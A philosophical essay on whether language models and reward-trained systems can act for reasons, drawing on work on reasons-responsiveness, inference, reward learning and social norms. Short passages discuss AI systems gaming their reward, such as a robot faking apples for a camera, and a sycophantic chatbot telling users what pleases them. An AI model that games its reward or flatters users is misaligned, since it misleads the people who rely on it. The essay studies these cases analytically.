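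On Arpaly and Schroeder's positive account, someone acts for a reason when her beliefs and desires cause the action *because* they make it reasonable. The "because" excludes accidents like one that Donald Davidson described. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that he lets go. His desire and belief favour letting go and cause him to do it, but he doesn't let go for that reason. Wright's Simple Proposal had the same gap, and Arpaly and Schroeder only sketch a way of filling it.

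Arpaly had already argued, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), that what people think about their reasons can be irrelevant to whether they respond to them. In her example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. Huck finds that he can't do it and decides that he must be a bad boy. Arpaly thinks he deserves credit all the same, because their time on the raft has shown him that Jim is a person like himself. If she is right, Huck responds to the most important reason in the situation even though he is mistaken about his reasons. A sceptic could say that he simply likes Jim. We would then have to ask whether Huck would have helped a runaway he found tiresome, which is a question about how far his sensitivity to that reason extends, not about what he thinks of it.

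### Receptivity and reactivity

Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory recent papers on language models cite for opposite conclusions, want to know when people are morally responsible for what they do. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they look at the mechanism that produced an action, such as ordinary practical reasoning or a compulsion, and ask what it would have done if the reasons had been different. They distinguish two abilities:

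- *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise the reasons there are.
- *Reactivity* is the ability to turn the reasons one recognises into choices and actions.

A smoker who knows why she should stop, but lights up anyway, is receptive to reasons but does not react to them on this occasion. Fischer and Ravizza still want to hold weak-willed people responsible, so they demand much more receptivity than reactivity. The mechanism that produces the action must recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider could make sense of. Someone who thinks £1,000 is too much for a concert ticket but sees nothing wrong with £2,000 has not understood how prices count against going. But the mechanism need only react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise in one possible situation, because, they argue, a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any.

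Alfred Mele objected by describing an agoraphobic man who cannot bring himself to leave his house, even for his daughter's wedding next door, but would run out if the house were on fire. The man meets Fischer and Ravizza's condition on reactivity, yet it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. They could say that a fire would trigger a different mechanism, but that reply is hard to check because they offer no general rule for telling when two mechanisms are the same.

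*Against Coercion* appeals to the *weak* form of reasons-responsiveness, which requires only one alternative situation for receptivity as well. Fischer and Ravizza found this too weak, because someone who would respond to a single bizarre reason and nothing else would pass. A chatbot that withdraws a false answer when a user shows it a photograph meets the weak standard even if it also withdraws true answers when the user types in capital letters. The stronger standard is a much better one to test, because it requires the chatbot's withdrawals to form a sensible pattern.

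Their theory also requires the mechanism to be the agent's own, so it only partly fits the view that guidance is enough. For them, this ownership involves seeing oneself as an agent and as a fair target for praise and blame. "Recognise" could also mean either that a reason merely registers and affects what happens next, or that the agent thinks of it as a reason.

### Where association ends and inference begins

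Some philosophers of cognitive science have tried to say which processes in a creature or machine count as inference. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, compare several accounts that don't require the creature or machine to think about whether its premises support its conclusion.

Nicholas Shea distinguishes processes by whether they depend on their subject matter. In a *content-specific* computation, the step is good only because of the particular contents it connects, as when a model that has often processed the words "Curiosity killed the" produces "cat" next. A *non-content-specific* computation applies the same procedure whatever the contents are. Modus ponens, for example, works the same way for rain and for space-times.

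Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum set a stricter standard, which they call a *bare inferential transition*. A step from one mental state to another is of this kind if:

- both states have parts arranged like the words of a sentence;
- a rule in the system's architecture applies to the states because of that arrangement;
- nothing else intervenes to produce the step.

The transition is "bare" because the thinker need not be conscious of it or approve of it. If she is also disposed to endorse it, the transition is "rich."

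Cameron Buckner looks for a minimal standard for inference that animals without language can meet. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, retell his example of lions that have learned to hunt giraffes. Lions normally avoid giraffes because a kick can kill, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. A lioness who sees one there judges it to be like the stuck giraffes she has met before, and attacks. Her judgement rests on similarity rather than a rule of logic, but it lets her treat the same animal as dangerous in one place and as prey in another. Gottlieb and colleagues add that after a storm the sand might be slightly too shallow to hold the giraffe. The lioness would then make a bad inference and be kicked in the head, but it would still be an inference.

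The man who woke up and concluded that the streets were wet could have reached that conclusion in several ways, and the accounts classify them differently.

| How he gets from rain to wet streets | Shea | Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Buckner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thought of rain calls up the thought of wet streets, because the two have often come together | Content-specific | Association | Association |
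| He judges this morning to be like other mornings when the streets were wet, and would judge differently of a covered arcade | Largely content-specific | Not a bare inferential transition | Inference |
| A general procedure works out where water goes on a mental map of the town | Non-content-specific | Not a bare inferential transition, since a map isn't built like a sentence | Inference |
| A rule of modus ponens operates on two sentence-like thoughts | Non-content-specific | Bare inferential transition | Inference |

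Buckner would not sharply separate the top row from the rows below it, because he regards inference as a refined form of association. His account fits the lioness and small children best, but it makes it hard to say when a trained response has become flexible enough to count as responding to reasons.

On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's more precise account, a system has a rule if the rule would describe all its relevant steps in a world where it made no errors, regardless of how often it actually conforms to the rule. To apply this, we have to know which steps are errors, and modus ponens and a bent rule would count different steps as errors. Their account helps by identifying where in the mind to look for the rule, but it doesn't answer Kripke's question of what makes it one rule rather than the other.

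Gottlieb and colleagues think that if language models have thoughts at all, they only associate them. Their test is how a transition from one thought to another can be changed. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk will afterwards feel sick at its smell, even if she learns that poison was to blame and not the fish. Information can't weaken such a link; only *extinction* (meeting the smell many times without getting sick) or *counterconditioning* (pairing it with something pleasant) can. They then consider the ways of changing what a language model does. More training on text resembles extinction, and training on human ratings resembles counterconditioning. Adjusting the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words does not target any particular transition.

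If you tell a chatbot that the alarm is only a test, it changes its advice immediately, whereas extinguishing a conditioned response takes repetition. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that the chatbot is responding to a reason. They argue that a consideration can be someone's reason only if she believes it, that a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and that conversation doesn't change the weights. The claim that beliefs must be in the weights seems to me the weakest step in their argument. People with severe amnesia can't store new long-term memories, but if you tell one of them that the alarm is a test, she can still conclude that she need not leave, so a belief that lasts only as long as a conversation can be a premise in it. Millière and Buckner are also less pessimistic than Gottlieb and colleagues, partly because researchers have found relevant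 circuits inside small models trained on formal tasks.

### Killing for the right reasons

An autonomous weapon might one day choose its targets more accurately than soldiers do. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that something would still be wrong with letting it choose. They compare the weapon with a racist who enlists because he wants to kill people of the enemy's race, but who only ever kills legitimate targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him, even if he never made a mistake. In outline:

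1. When someone decides to kill, it matters whether she does so for the reasons that justify the killing, and not only whether the killing is justified.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must either act from a suitable belief and desire or take the consideration to count in favour of acting.
3. Machines have no beliefs or desires, and they take nothing to count in favour of anything.
4. So a machine cannot kill for the right reasons.
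5. So there is a moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill, though fewer mistakes could outweigh it.

They also argue that no list of rules can capture good moral judgement, so nobody could program a machine to have it. This argument is stronger against a program built from hand-written rules than against a language model, which learns from examples.

The third step carries most of the weight. Purves and his co-authors suggest that moral judgement may need a felt quality, and in later work Purves and Jenkins, with Brian Talbot, say outright that robots cannot act for reasons because they are not conscious. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, attacks this link between acting for reasons and having experiences:

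1. Acting for a reason takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and people have many of these without feeling anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and packs her passport accordingly, without there being anything it is like to believe it.
2. An agent can notice morally relevant features without feeling anything, for instance because somebody tells it that a person is in pain.
3. An agent recognises such a feature as a reason if the feature counts for or against an option when the agent evaluates what to do.
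4. An agent controls its decisions in the relevant way if it would decide differently when the reasons were different.
5. Responding to moral reasons consists of noticing, recognising and controlling in these ways, so an agent without experiences could do it.

Semler distinguishes noticing a relevant feature from recognising a reason. In Semler's example, Aleks is choosing a way home, and the quick route would injure a bystander. Aleks notices a relevant feature if he picks out the injury as morally significant, and recognises a reason if he counts the injury against taking that route.

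Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must feel the pull of its reasons. Semler replies that people sometimes decide well when they feel nothing in particular, or when their feelings pull them the wrong way. If we learned that someone had made a series of careful moral decisions without feelings playing any part, we would not call her unresponsive to reasons.

One objection to Semler's argument for her first step is that Kaitlyn's belief about Switzerland, though unfelt, belongs to someone who has many experiences, and perhaps that is partly why it counts as a belief. Semler can reply that none of the leading theories of belief mentions experience, so the burden of proof seems to fall on those who think it essential. But Semler concludes only that a machine's lack of consciousness is not an obstacle. Purves and his co-authors could accept this and still say that no weapon has any beliefs.

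### Evidence about words and beliefs about the world

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, offer an argument against a language model's having thoughts that makes no use of consciousness. With the details that Gottlieb and colleagues report, it goes like this:

1. Thinkers are by and large rational, meaning that their premises usually entail or support their conclusions.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, its premises are about which words tend to follow which.
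3. Its conclusions are about the world, for example that Paris is in France.
4. Facts about which words follow which are poor support for conclusions like that.
5. So if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
6. So ChatGPT does not think.

One could defend ChatGPT's rationality by supposing that its conclusions are also about words. Stoljar and Zhang think this helps little, because ChatGPT would then think only about words.

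Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first step. A pupil who makes a mistake in a proof has still inferred something, so a creature that always reasoned badly would still be a thinker, though a bad one. They are right about the pupil. But Stoljar and Zhang have in mind the extreme case, in which *nothing* a creature concluded ever had anything to do with its evidence. It is hard to see what we would gain by calling that creature's states premises and conclusions.

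The fourth step is doubtful too. People mostly write that Paris is in France because it is, so patterns in their writing carry information about where Paris is. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière 2023) cites tests in which researchers used the internal states of language models to predict the coordinates of cities better than chance. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that information in the text is evidence *for the model* only if the model also has some reason to trust what people write.

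The most serious challenge is to the second step, and concerns what a model's internal states are about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways and learns to imitate their messages. It has never seen a coconut, so it seems that its signal "coconut" cannot mean anything to it. Mollo and Millière answer with a standard account of how brain states come to be about things. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges because edges cause them to fire and because evolution selected them for doing so. Selection explains how the cells can be wrong, since a cell that fires when there is no edge has failed to do what it was selected to do.

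Language models have a causal link to Paris through the people who wrote about it. Next-word prediction selects for keeping track of words, and it isn't obvious that this involves keeping track of cities. But further training on people's judgements of a model's answers selects for internal states that help produce true answers. Mollo and Millière argue that this can give those states the function of carrying information about the world. If so, the model's thought that Paris is in France need not start from a premise about words, just as someone who sees the edge of a table does not start from a premise about her neurons.

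How well this reply works depends on what the training favoured. If raters approve of pleasing falsehoods as readily as truths, they select for states that track what raters like. Even so, the reply removes the general reason for thinking that a system trained on text could draw conclusions only from facts about text.

### Guidance without grasp

All these accounts face the objection that a system could be reliably guided by reasons without knowing that they are reasons. Semler imagines someone who gives every moral consideration its proper weight and acts accordingly, perhaps because she follows a rulebook, but understands none of it. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet similarly argues that when a language model writes several explanations of something and settles on the most frequent one, it has not weighed them as competing reasons.

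A defender of guidance can agree with the objector about both cases but deny that they prove the objection. Counting votes is a poor way to weigh explanations, because it would give the same result whether the popular explanation was sound or obviously flawed. The woman with the rulebook, meanwhile, can't do a lot of what people who understand can do. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of what people can do when they understand why something is so. They can follow someone else's explanation, give it in their own words, draw the right conclusion from it, and do the same in a similar but not identical case. If the woman could do all this, including in situations that the book left out, it would be odd to insist that she still had no grasp of the reasons. On this reply, grasping a reason consists in being guided by it flexibly enough.

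This view needs qualifying because of a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a vast table of every possible exchange. It could explain itself well and deal with any variation, yet it would grasp nothing. The defender therefore has to explain where the flexibility comes from. On the accounts of inference, the same general procedure has to produce the answer in many different cases, rather than a separate entry for each. Millière and Buckner note that language models are not machines of Block's kind, since they produce text that their training data did not contain and can memorise only a limited amount. A more careful sceptic says that the models handle cases close to their training examples but fail on more distant ones.

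A failure counts against an ability only if lacking the ability explains it best. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a pupil who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The best explanation is that she never learned arithmetic. But some language models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, not letter by letter, which is more like bad eyesight than bad counting. People make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

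We risk excusing every failure in this way. We should accept an excuse only if we can check it independently, for instance by putting spaces between the letters of "strawberry" and seeing whether the model now counts correctly. If removing the supposed obstacle changes nothing, the failure should count against the model.

Requiring more flexibility also brings this view closer to its rivals. Suppose Carol learns that after a bad night she tends to dismiss alarms too quickly, and she slept badly last night. She has learned nothing about the bell or the engineer, but she ought to be less sure that she has read the situation correctly. To be guided by this kind of information, an agent has to treat its own judgement as possibly wrong. A defender of guidance who includes this in being "flexible enough" accepts much of what the Kantians asked for, but treats it as one more skill that an agent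 can have to a greater or lesser degree.

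## Whether systems trained by reward can act for reasons

If responding to reasons only requires being flexibly guided by the right considerations, nothing obvious stops a machine from learning to do it. But developers do much of a machine's training with a reward signal, which doesn't record why the rewarded behaviour was good. A natural suspicion is that a machine trained this way can only repeat whatever earned high rewards. Whether this is true depends partly on what the machine stores as it learns.

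### Two kinds of reward learner

Suppose a machine can press either of two levers. Lever A gives food, which is worth 1 to the machine, and lever B gives water, which is worth 0.4.

A *habit learner* stores one number for each lever, its estimate of how much reward a press will bring, and usually presses the lever with the higher number. After each press it corrects that lever's number:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

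Q is the stored value, r is the latest reward, and α, the learning rate, sets how far Q moves towards r. After enough presses, the machine stores a value close to 1 for A and close to 0.4 for B, but nothing about food or water.

A *forward searcher* keeps one record of what each lever delivers and another of what each thing is worth. To choose, it looks up what each press would deliver and compares what those things are worth. Computer scientists call habit learners "model-free" and forward searchers "model-based", because only forward searchers have a model of their surroundings.

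Now food loses all its value, and both machines learn this from a bowl of food in another room. The forward searcher changes its entry for food to 0. The next time it faces the levers, it calculates that A leads to something worth 0 and B to something worth 0.4, so it presses B. The habit learner has no entry for food to change, so it keeps preferring A until enough presses have gone unrewarded. With α = 0.1, each unrewarded press reduces A's stored value by 10%.

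| Presses of A since food lost its value | Stored value of A | Lever it prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | A |
| 1 | 0.900 | A |
| 4 | 0.656 | A |
| 8 | 0.430 | A |
| 9 | 0.387 | B |

The habit learner therefore needs nine more presses of A before it prefers B. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay, but even with α = 1 the learner would have to press A once first. News about food can't affect what it does at the levers, just as the caretaker's news about the test couldn't affect Ann, who heads for the stairs whenever the bell rings.

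People may well learn in both ways. In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) explains moral judgement with the same two algorithms. One assigns value directly to kinds of action from past experience, and the other derives an action's value from a causal model of its outcomes. So if learning from reward ruled out acting for reasons, much human action might not be done for reasons either.

### Butlin on reward and agency

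The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that reward learners are agents in a minimal sense. He starts from Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought can come to govern behaviour only through learning. Butlin illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of its visual system occurs when red pellets are in view, and because pecking at them is rewarded, that state comes to cause pecking. The connection forms because the state correlates with red pellets. On Dretske's theory, the state now represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because of what the state represents. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with the temperature, but an engineer connected that state to the heating, so the thermostat doesn't act.

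Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into a thousand categories, learned to output "panda" when its internal state correlated with pictures of pandas. It meets the conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. AlexNet was trained by *supervised learning*, in which the trainer supplies the correct output for each input and the system adjusts itself to come closer to it. Its output for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A reward learner receives only a numerical reward and a new situation, which depends partly on what it just did.

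Butlin thinks this is the difference that matters. For him, an agent must have learned to produce its outputs in a way that is sensitive to their *instrumental value*, meaning what they make possible later. The lever machines don't qualify as I have described them, because no press changes the choice that follows. Suppose, though, that the levers are behind a door and that opening it earns nothing. A habit learner can still learn to open it if it corrects its values with a slightly longer rule:

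Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the resulting situation, and γ discounts later rewards. If A is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the value of opening the door rises towards 0.9, although opening it has never earned any reward. The machine learns to open the door because doing so gives access to food.

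On this account, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. Butlin accepts that a perfect mimic of the door-opener made by supervised learning would not be an agent, while a reward learner remains one after its training ends. He also denies agency to language models trained only to predict the next word, because their outputs don't affect their later inputs during that training. But when developers then reward whole answers, each word changes what can follow it, and the reward depends on the sequence. A model trained this way seems to meet his condition, at least where that training explains what it writes.

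None of this shows that the door-opener has reasons. For that, Butlin turns to forward search. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that learners capable of it do something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The argument is roughly this:

1. A forward searcher represents what its actions lead to and how valuable the results are.
2. Given its goals, the fact that an action leads to something valuable counts in favour of that action.
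3. The forward searcher uses its representation of this fact to choose.
4. So it acts on the basis of facts that count in favour of what it does, which is to act for reasons.

The lever example shows why he needs forward search for this. The fact that A gives food is a reason to press A as long as food is worth having. The forward searcher represents this fact and stops acting on it when food is no longer worth having. The habit learner also presses A because A gives food, since getting food raised the value it stores for pressing A, but it doesn't represent that fact.

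### Dung's stricter standard

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung thinks Butlin describes a real capacity but mislabels it as acting for reasons. Dung treats agency as a profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy (starting to act without a prompt, and relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge), efficacy (affecting the world without others' help), planning, and acting for reasons. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. He counts forward search as an advanced form of goal-directedness, but thinks acting for reasons requires more.

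Dung worries that brains also choose among movements by predicting their outcomes. When you reach for a cup, such predictions guide your hand, but you can't reflect on them and they aren't *your* reasons for anything. He therefore proposes two conditions that together would be enough for a system to act for reasons. First, it has beliefs that are separate from its motives, combine freely with one another and with different motives, and change in response to new evidence. Second, it can consider its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them.

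The forward searcher meets a little of what Dung requires of beliefs. It records that A gives food separately from what food is worth, so it can combine the same information with a new value. Dung allows that some present or near-future systems of this kind might have beliefs in the full sense. He and Butlin then differ mainly over reflection. Dung leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some less sophisticated way, which seems wise, because a strict requirement of reflection would exclude young children who appear to act for reasons.

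### Finding means and weighing support

One objection is that even a very good planner may be sensitive only to means. Finding out which action leads to food is different from considering whether anything justifies that action. If so, forward search is a mechanical version of what Butterfill calls information-based but unreflective action, like the woman's when she ran for the bus.

Undercutting evidence makes the gap easier to see. Suppose the forward searcher has recorded that A gives food, and then learns that an experimenter was dropping the food in by hand during all those trials, whether or not anyone pressed a lever. This removes its grounds for thinking that A gives food, although A might still do so. A program that stores its model as a simple table can't represent this. It can change the entry for A if it presses the lever and no food comes, but it has no record of the evidence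 behind the entry. An engineer could build a learner that kept such records and became less certain when one of its sources turned out to be bad. That learner would be sensitive to how well its evidence supports its model, not just to means. So the objection holds against the simplest forward searchers, but not against forward search in general.

A planner might also need to ask whether an effective action is one it ought to take. Baum, Dargasz and Jahn (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, try to make this possible by adding a separate module to a reward learner. The module ranks normative reasons by priority, derives the system's obligations from them, and blocks any action that the best reasons don't support. A "moral judge" improves the module by giving feedback on particular cases. This could make a machine much safer. But the part that pursues reward need not respond to any of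 these reasons, and may be like a driver whose car can't exceed the speed limit. Whether the whole system acts for moral reasons depends on whether we count the module as part of the agent, and the module's priorities still come from the judge.

### Values from outside

That the priorities come from somebody else is, for many people, the main trouble with reward. The lever machine never decided that food was worth 1, and it can't ask whether food is worth pursuing. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk from May 2026, turns this into an argument about praise and blame:

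1. A reward learner's aims come from its reward function (the rule that assigns rewards), which a designer or biology has to fix in advance.
2. An agent that knows what its actions lead to, and makes no mistakes, chooses what its reward function favours. If the function favours cheese over grapes, the agent may end up with grapes through ignorance or by accident, but it can't choose them knowingly and competently.
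3. Learning can't revise the reward function, because the reward function is what determines which changes count as improvements.
4. So an agent with a bad reward function can't knowingly and competently do good instead, and can't learn its way to a better function.
5. So it isn't morally responsible for the bad things it does.

Sripada considers several ways an agent might escape a reward function fixed in advance. Random choices would only make the agent less predictable. A higher-order reward function that selected the ordinary one would itself be fixed in advance. One could reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and let it reason out what that is, but another agent that started with the aim of serving its selfish interests could follow the same reasoning and find that the conclusion gave it no motive to act. People who start with different opinions tend to agree once they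 have enough evidence, but this doesn't solve the problem either. Evidence changes their opinions, not the standard of accuracy by which they learn, and Sripada says the reward function corresponds to that standard.

He adds that if people are reward learners, which he regards as an open empirical question, then they aren't truly responsible either. That should make us hesitate to use the argument to separate machines from people.

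The second step relies heavily on the word "competently". If a mistake is just a departure from what the reward function favours, then by definition no agent can competently choose grapes. A reward function also may not capture everything an agent could aim at. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the idea that all goals amount to maximizing reward one of the field's dogmas.

At the same symposium, de Font-Reaulx (2026) offered a different view in *Evidentialism about Reward*. He thinks that reward signals, at least in people and other animals, are *evidence* of value. We use the signal from the retina to judge how far away a tree is, but our judgement is about the tree. Similarly, the pleasure of a doughnut is evidence that doughnuts are good for us to pursue, and reading that this one has 600 calories can make us want it less. An agent that treated reward this way could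 discount a reward that it knew somebody had manufactured, as we discount an optical illusion once we know how it works. Undercutting evidence could therefore affect what the agent wanted as well as what it believed.

This partly lets an agent question its values, but Sripada has a reply. De Font-Reaulx says that the agent is ultimately trying to estimate what he calls basic value, which never changes. The agent can learn that it was wrong about doughnuts, but it can't reject basic value. It may even stay wrong about doughnuts if its signals are systematically misleading, for instance if healthy eating is what matters but sweetness is the only signal.

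A different reply denies that responsibility requires control over one's deepest aims. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, compare two taxi drivers. Travis cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane, sees that his passengers aren't looking, and runs the man over to save time. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that does the same thing for the same purpose. We can blame Travis, in the sense of disapproving of him, without asking how he became so ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues argue that we can blame Tesber in the same sense, because what it did expresses a lack of good will. They don't claim that Tesber deserves punishment. Sripada means a kind of responsibility that can make punishment appropriate, so both sides could be right.

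Acting for a reason requires less than responsibility does. Sripada's agent may open a box because there is cheese in it, and nothing in his argument shows that the cheese isn't its reason. A father didn't choose to care about his daughter, but her fever is still his reason for phoning the doctor. Unlike the lever machine, he can question one concern in the light of others. He might wonder whether he is fussing over her because he is anxious about his job. A machine that values only food and water can compare them, but it has no other concerns it could use to question either. This is a serious limitation of simple reward learners, and it comes from how few concerns they have, not from where those concerns originated. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) say that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, but that nothing in the idea of agency requires this.

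### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

A reward can cause a system's disposition without being what the system aims at. Imagine a robot that learns to pick apples. A camera above the basket counts the apples, and a computer turns the count into a reward. After training, the robot reliably fills the basket. It may aim to get apples into the basket, to get the camera to see apples, or to get the computer to produce a high number. All three aims would have led to the same rewards, so we can't tell from the training record which one it has. We could learn more by leaving a photograph of apples within its reach and seeing whether it holds the photograph up to the camera.

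The answer depends partly on the learning method. A habit learner's stored values are estimates of future reward, so they are at least about reward. In other methods, the reward only determines how strongly each round of training adjusts the system, and the trained system need not represent reward at all. Developers can also switch off the reward after training, and the system will keep behaving as it learned to.

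Writers on AI safety disagree about how often systems trained by reward come to aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, contrasts the view that this happens only under narrow conditions with the writer Gwern's view that it happens with a broad range of algorithms. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that even a system that plans by searching ahead can have desires that differ from its reward. A capable system that understood how its training worked might well find that pursuing reward directly earned the most reward, so we can't dismiss the possibility, but we have to establish it for each system.

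This also weakens Sripada's argument as applied to trained machines. If the robot has come to care about apples and not about the reward number, then we can't infer from its reward function what it can knowingly choose.

*Against Coercion* is more hopeful, because language models can track their users' reasons. It suggests that a system that can respond to someone else's reasons should be able to respond to its own. One reply is that a salesman may track his customers' reasons closely while caring only about his commission. Similarly, a model could be good at tracking users' reasons whether it aims to help them, please them or earn reward.

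### The comparison with upbringing

People learn from reward too. Suppose Maya's parents praised her as a child whenever she returned extra change that a shopkeeper had given her by mistake. She may have done it for the praise at six, but at thirty she returns a twenty-pound note even though nobody would know if she kept it, because otherwise the shopkeeper will be short at the end of the day. The praise helps explain why she is honest, but it isn't her reason for returning the note. If she learned that the note had fallen from her own purse, she would keep it. Her brother had the same upbringing and may still return money only when somebody is there to praise him.

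Sripada describes how a person can come to value something apart from the rewards that first drew him to it. A boy enjoys his father's company and displays of athleticism, watches the Detroit Lions with him, and grows attached to the team, so that its success becomes rewarding in itself. Sripada takes this to show how a fixed set of inborn rewards can give rise to new ones. The example also suggests why a list of the original rewards would be a poor guide to what he cares about as an adult.

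Practice and feedback may even be how abilities of this sort normally arise. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the fragility of a vase, which results from its structure, from abilities such as playing chess or moral reasoning, which someone has to build up by trying and adjusting. They argue that reward learners can have abilities that are built up this way, whereas programs based on hand-written logical rules have only dispositions like the vase's. They describe the abilities of truly intelligent machines as a distinct type, different from those of people.

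The comparison with Maya has limits. Her parents' praise expressed approval as well as making her honesty more likely. They probably also told her why the shopkeeper needed the money, and she could argue with them. A reward signal includes no such explanation, though a language model has usually been trained on text containing many explanations before its developers start to reward it.

We can still use a system's history to decide which suspicions to take seriously. Chai and Railton mention that OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it had become sycophantic after a change apparently meant to make it more agreeable. If raters have rewarded a model for agreeing with them, we should check whether it changes its answers to suit the user. We can do that by varying the user's stated opinion while keeping the evidence the same.

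## The view that rationality is itself a matter of social expectation

Maya's parents used praise to teach her honesty, and people learn to reason partly in the same way. A teacher writes "this doesn't follow" in a pupil's margin, and a journal rejects a paper because the experiment had no control group. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) hold that being rational means meeting the standards of justification that one's community enforces through such approval and disapproval. Most philosophers would say instead that these reactions help people to recognise good reasons, which would be good even if nobody approved of them.

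They developed the theory from a much longer paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024). Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory. They use language models to explain people, as well as the reverse.

### Acting by completing a pattern

The theory treats a person as if she had a language model in her head. Her brain predicts what she will do next, and she does what it predicts. In outline:

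1. She observes something, such as a ringing bell.
2. The observation enters her *global workspace*, a sort of mental noticeboard that the rest of her mind can read.
3. Her memory adds past experiences that resemble what is already there.
4. A *pattern-completion network* adds further thoughts, predicting each from everything in the workspace so far.
5. The same network predicts her action, and she carries it out.
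6. The whole sequence goes into her memory, where it can affect what she does later.

In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on a table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. If the banana were a plate instead, she would not need a memory that plates are inedible, because the network already contains that kind of knowledge.

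The network can also work through a series of questions. Following the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, Leibo and colleagues suggest that a person identifies her situation and what sort of person she is, then answers "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" They don't claim that people literally ask themselves this. Another routine is to list the options, work out the consequences of each and choose the one with the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues think some communities teach this procedure, whereas many economists treat it as the basic form of human choice.

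They distinguish norms by where the actor stores them. An *explicit norm* is one that people can state in words, such as a law, and it guides Alice only when she brings it to mind. An *implicit norm*, such as how close to stand to somebody in conversation, has become part of the network itself, so she follows it automatically and may be unable to say exactly what it is. Enough practice turns an explicit norm into an implicit one, as can happen with modus ponens in someone who has used it many times. This would explain how people can infer without first consulting a rule, which Boghossian found hard to explain. It doesn't solve Kripke's problem, because the network's habits would fit a bent rule equally well.

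### What counts as a sanction

In this theory, a *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. Ben, for example, remembers people leaving when an alarm rings. He is *convention-sensitive* if replacing all these memories with memories of people staying at their desks would make him less likely to leave and more likely to stay. In the version of the definition that takes account of context, his probability of staying must also rise steadily with the fraction of memories replaced.

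A *sanction* is socially caused information that reverses which of two actions is more likely. Let c be the context, let s be a colleague's remark that only idiots sit through alarms, and let p be the probability that the network assigns to an action. The remark is a sanction if

p(stay | c) > p(leave | c), but p(stay | c, s) < p(leave | c, s).

Behaviour is *normative* when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The convention must hold among strangers, not just within a family or a group of friends.

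Sanctions in this sense differ from the rewards that trained the lever machines, which were numbers somebody had to set in advance. A sanction is something people say or do, and it affects behaviour by becoming part of the context from which the network predicts. People have to learn which gestures express disapproval. Bystanders can learn from a sanction too. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, your friend learns what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister doesn't hear you. People can also discount sanctions when they treat them as information. If Ben learns that the colleagues who glared at him were actors, this news enters his workspace alongside the glares and can change what he does immediately, without the repetition that the habit learner needed.

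Neuroscientific evidence doesn't clearly favour a theory that leaves out reward. In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues concede that their theory does not immediately suggest a role for dopamine, which the standard account links to reward. They also cite research in which a brain region tracked social approval much as it tracks other rewards.

Leibo and colleagues' formula for a sanction is also too broad. When the caretaker tells Carol about the test, he gives her socially caused information that makes staying more likely than leaving. According to the formula, he has sanctioned her, though he expressed no opinion about what she should do. Anyone whose argument changes somebody's mind has also issued a sanction by this formula. Leibo and colleagues do write that sanctions convey approval or disapproval, which would exclude what the caretaker said. But the formula omits this condition, so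 it doesn't distinguish learning that one's evidence is bad from giving in to pressure.

### Rationality as one norm among others

Some norms concern what counts as a good argument or adequate evidence. Leibo and colleagues (2024) call these *epistemic norms* and use them to define justification. For a group S, x justifies y if S's epistemic norms make it acceptable to say that x justifies y. A group that values experiments will ask for data, while one that values intuition may be satisfied if y feels right given x.

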